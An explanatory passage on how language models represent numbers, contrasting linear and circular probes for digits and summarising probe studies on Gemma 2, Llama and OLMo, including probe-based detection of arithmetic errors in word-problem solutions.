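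A linear regression assumes that moving in one direction through the hidden states steadily increases the number. Digits may instead lie on a circle, with 9 next to 0. Suppose the digit d sits at an angle of 36° × d, so that the hidden state contains cos(36°d) and sin(36°d). Any weighted sum of these two values rises and falls as d goes round the circle. The best linear fit is

estimate = 4.5 − cos(36°d) − 3.08 sin(36°d)

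| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The estimates for 0 and 4 are identical, as are those for 5 and 9, so rounding cannot recover the digits. A circular probe computes two weighted sums and converts them into an angle, which identifies every digit exactly.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and trained probes at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the model's answer. Linear regression failed at every layer, but a circular probe, a ten-class logistic regression and a small neural network all reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers.

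Logistic regression is also linear in the hidden state, but it computes a separate weighted sum for each digit. If the digits lie on a circle, the weights for digit k can point towards k's position. The score for k when the hidden state encodes digit d is then cos(36°(d − k)), which is highest when k = d. Linear regression fails because it needs a single sum to increase evenly from 0 to 9. The logistic probe would also work for other arrangements, so its success does not establish that the digits form a circle. The circular probe's success is better evidence because it uses only two directions.

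Kadlčík and colleagues found similar periodic patterns for whole numbers in input embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. Each number from 0 to 999 has only one such vector, so they tested their probes on numbers left out of training. Their sinusoidal probe compares a number's embedding with learned combinations of sines and cosines, one for each candidate from 0 to 999. It identified the exact number almost every time in most models and clearly outperformed linear and log-linear regression.

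These results are compatible with the magnitude probes of Yuchi and colleagues. An error of 2.3% is small when comparing sizes, but it is about 13 for a number like 570, so a probe with that error would rarely give the exact number. Earlier work described by Kadlčík and colleagues suggests that models represent numbers by combining a linear component with periodic ones.

The sinusoidal probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings lack the usual wave pattern. Yet that model made errors on only 0.05% of additions, so the probe failed because its assumption about the representation was wrong, not because the model lacked numerical information. In Llama 3 1B, the probe decoded four numbers incorrectly (0, 4, 977 and 999). Adjusting their embeddings to fit the pattern reduced errors on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%, which suggests that the model uses this pattern.

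### Detecting arithmetic errors

Sun and colleagues also trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct sum. These were more than 90% accurate in late layers on a dataset in which the model got half of the answers wrong. It seems unlikely that the probes were doing the addition themselves, because probes could recover the digits of the two original numbers at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but could recover the sum only in much later layers. The researchers suggest that the hidden states contain partial, noisy information about the result, which the probes refine.

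When the probe for the model's answer and the probe for the correct answer disagree, the model's answer is probably wrong. On a balanced dataset, most detectors of this kind, including a single network trained directly on correctness, were over 90% accurate. But if only 5% of a model's answers were wrong and the detector were 90% accurate on both right and wrong answers, only about a third of the answers it flagged would be errors.

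The detectors also worked on written solutions to word problems that required only addition. Although trained only on plain sums, they were about 85% accurate at judging individual steps. The best detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of them were wrong. The researchers then asked the model to redo the flagged steps. With the most effective wording of this request, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps and left all 22 correct ones unchanged.
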